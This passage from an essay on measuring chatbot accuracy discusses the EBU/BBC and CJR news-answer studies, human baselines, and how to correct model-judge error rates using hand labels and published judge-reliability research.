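The BBC ran an earlier round of its study using answers from December 2024, so its results can be compared over six months. Answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on this 14-point drop is about ±8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Answers with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin on this 6-point drop is about ±7, so there may have been no real improvement.

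The two rounds also differed in the assistant versions and questions they used. For three of the four assistants, the first round used business or paid versions and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some progress. But the second round's organisers had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, and this would make the improvement look larger than it was. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

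A change in the refusal rate can also distort a trend. The EBU cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Suppose a chatbot declines 31% of questions and gets 20% of the rest wrong, so that about 14% of all questions get a wrong answer. If it starts answering every question and still gets 20% wrong, that share rises from 14% to 20%, although its answers are no less accurate.

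To measure a trend properly, researchers would keep a fixed set of questions and have the same annotators mark old and new answers together, with the dates removed. The annotators need to judge old answers by the facts on the day the chatbot gave them, as the EBU's journalists did. A fixed set can also become outdated or end up in the models' training data, so a second set of fresh questions each year is a useful check.

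In an October 2025 press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45%, more than a year after the assistants had written the answers. The article gave the study's date, so readers can at least see how old the figure is.

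### The "more than 60%" figure

A 2026 WIRED article cited an even older figure, an error rate of over 60%. It comes from CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In February 2025, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked them to identify its headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

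The figure measures how often the tools failed to trace a quotation to its source, not how often chatbots are wrong in general. CJR notes that the task may not reflect typical use, that each tool received each excerpt only once, and that the findings don't extend to all models.

The figure may not hold in 2026 because the models tested are old. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of *Time* magazine, made a similar point to CJR: "Today is the worst that the product will ever be." The BBC's figures also suggest that error rates can change within six months. But a study's age doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Saturn's recent models still failed most of its questions, although that was a different task with a demanding standard.

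A new test would be better evidence than either argument. CJR published its data, so another team could give the same excerpts to current tools. That team should also use excerpts from new articles, since the old ones may have been copied to other websites or included in training data.

A second objection is that the study gives no human error rate for the same task, so readers can't tell whether 60% is unusually bad or the task is hard. But the researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so a careful person with a search engine would probably identify nearly all of them, apart from an occasional mistake in copying a date.

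This comparison is still indirect, and it favours the search engine. The researchers picked only excerpts on which Google succeeded, so the test can't show how often Google fails. Anyone who cites the 60% to argue that chatbots are less reliable than journalists would also need to know how often journalists get the same questions wrong.

### What would a human baseline look like?

Some researchers judge human and machine writing by the same rules. In the study of discharge summaries described earlier, clinicians scored both physicians' and AI summaries, and Dou and colleagues' annotators marked paragraphs by people as well as by GPT-3. But there is no comparable figure for people to set against the EBU's 45%.

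The EBU could create a human baseline by asking journalists to answer the same 30 questions and mixing their answers with the chatbots'. Other journalists would then rate all the answers without knowing who wrote them. The chatbots' 45% rate of significant issues would look very poor if the rate for human answers was 10%, but if it was 40%, the chatbots' rate would mostly reflect how hard the standard is to meet.

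The second result is more plausible than it sounds. Under the EBU's rules, an answer with no direct link to a source has a significant issue, so an accurate newspaper article without links would have one too. Annotators also mark some correct statements as faulty, so even a writer who made no mistakes would have a fault rate above zero. Measuring a human baseline would help to reveal this.

When a chatbot's error rate is compared with people's, the choice of people matters a great deal, because a specialist with a free afternoon, a reporter with ten minutes and an ordinary person with a search engine would all have different error rates. For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search the web, the most relevant comparison is with the ordinary person using a search engine. A newsroom considering whether to let a chatbot draft its articles should compare it with its own reporters.

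Length also matters, because a person might answer in 50 words and a chatbot in 300. Researchers could ask both for answers of about the same length, or report the number of faults alongside the share of claims that are faulty. They would probably also have to standardise the layout, because headings and bullet points could reveal which answers came from the chatbot.

Comparing a system with a baseline doesn't show whether the system is good enough. If doctors and a chatbot both got 10% of doses wrong, the chatbot would be no worse than the doctors, but that error rate would still be too high for either.

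### Extending hand labels with a model judge

Because marking by hand is slow, researchers often can't check enough responses to detect a small difference. They can have people mark a random part of the sample and a model judge mark all of it, then use the hand labels to correct the judge's rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + (human rate − judge's rate on the hand-marked part).

Suppose the judge marks 16% of 10,000 responses as faulty. People check a random sample of 500 of these responses and find faults in 12%, while the judge finds faults in 16% of the same 500. The corrected rate is 16% + (12% − 16%), or 12%.

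The correction removes the judge's average bias, but how much it improves precision depends on how often the judge and the people agree about individual responses. The 500 hand labels alone give a margin of ±2.8 points. If, out of all responses, the judge flags 6% that people call sound and misses 2% that people call faulty, adding its 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin only to about ±2.5 points. If each kind of mistake occurs in 1% of responses, the margin falls to about ±1.4 points, which would otherwise require about 2,200 hand labels.

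The hand-marked part has to be a random sample. If people mark only the responses that are difficult for the judge, the judge will seem less accurate than it is, and the correction will be too large. The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before marking, and the researchers should choose the judge and its instructions before they see which model does better.

To compare two models, researchers also need a separate random sample of each model's responses. If the judge's rate is 3 points too high for one model and 3 points too low for the other, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the models is wrong by 6 points.

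### A nearly correct rate from many wrong verdicts

A model judge can get the total about right while misjudging many individual items. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates this, examined what share of Reddit posts about AI were toxic. Judging toxicity differs from finding factual faults, but the arithmetic is the same. Three researchers labelled 766 randomly sampled posts by hand and found 112 of them toxic (14.6%). The team then compared several model judges with these labels.

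*Precision* is the share of a judge's marks that agree with the human labels, and *recall* is the judge's sensitivity, measured against those labels. From these, one can work out roughly how many posts each judge marked:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Posts marked toxic | Toxicity rate | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | – | – | 112 | 14.6% | – |
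| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.79 | about 121 | 16% | about 56 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.38 | about 58 | 8% | about 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.98 | about 220 | 29% | about 112 |

GPT-5.4-mini's rate is only about one point too high, because the roughly 24 toxic posts it missed offset most of its roughly 33 false alarms. If a moderator deleted every post it flagged, more than a quarter of the deleted posts would be harmless.

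The other two judges seem fairly accurate, but one reports roughly half the correct rate and the other reports double. Accuracy, like raw agreement, can be high just because most posts are harmless, so it is a poor guide to whether a judge will report the right percentage.

The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to label about 336,000 posts. It marked 30.0% as toxic in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and 4.4% in general AI communities. The researchers drew a separate random sample from each group and, as one of several checks, corrected for the model's errors. A gap this large can remain even if the judge is fairly error-prone, but a gap of one or two points between models might not.

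### How often do judges lead to wrong conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 language models in place of human annotators. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from the human labels.

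About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with smaller ones. The judges more often missed a real difference than reported one that didn't exist. Even when they correctly found a difference, they often got its size wrong. Error rates were highest for borderline results, approaching 70%.

Researchers could also often get the result they wanted through their choice of judge and instructions. Where the human labels showed no difference between two groups, at least one combination of the tested models and prompts produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. Someone comparing two chatbots could likewise try several judges and report only the one that gave the result they wanted.

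These models date from 2025 or earlier. Baumann and colleagues found that better models carried less risk of leading to wrong conclusions, so current judges would probably do better. But higher accuracy did not eliminate the risk, and high agreement between human annotators on a task did not predict whether the models' labels would lead to sound conclusions.

Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the time researchers found a difference that didn't exist. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, that rate rose to between 30% and 40%. But researchers using only 100 labels will miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

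Statistical corrections brought false discoveries down to the intended level but increased, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real differences that researchers missed. If a corrected comparison finds no difference between two chatbots, the sample may have been too small to detect one.
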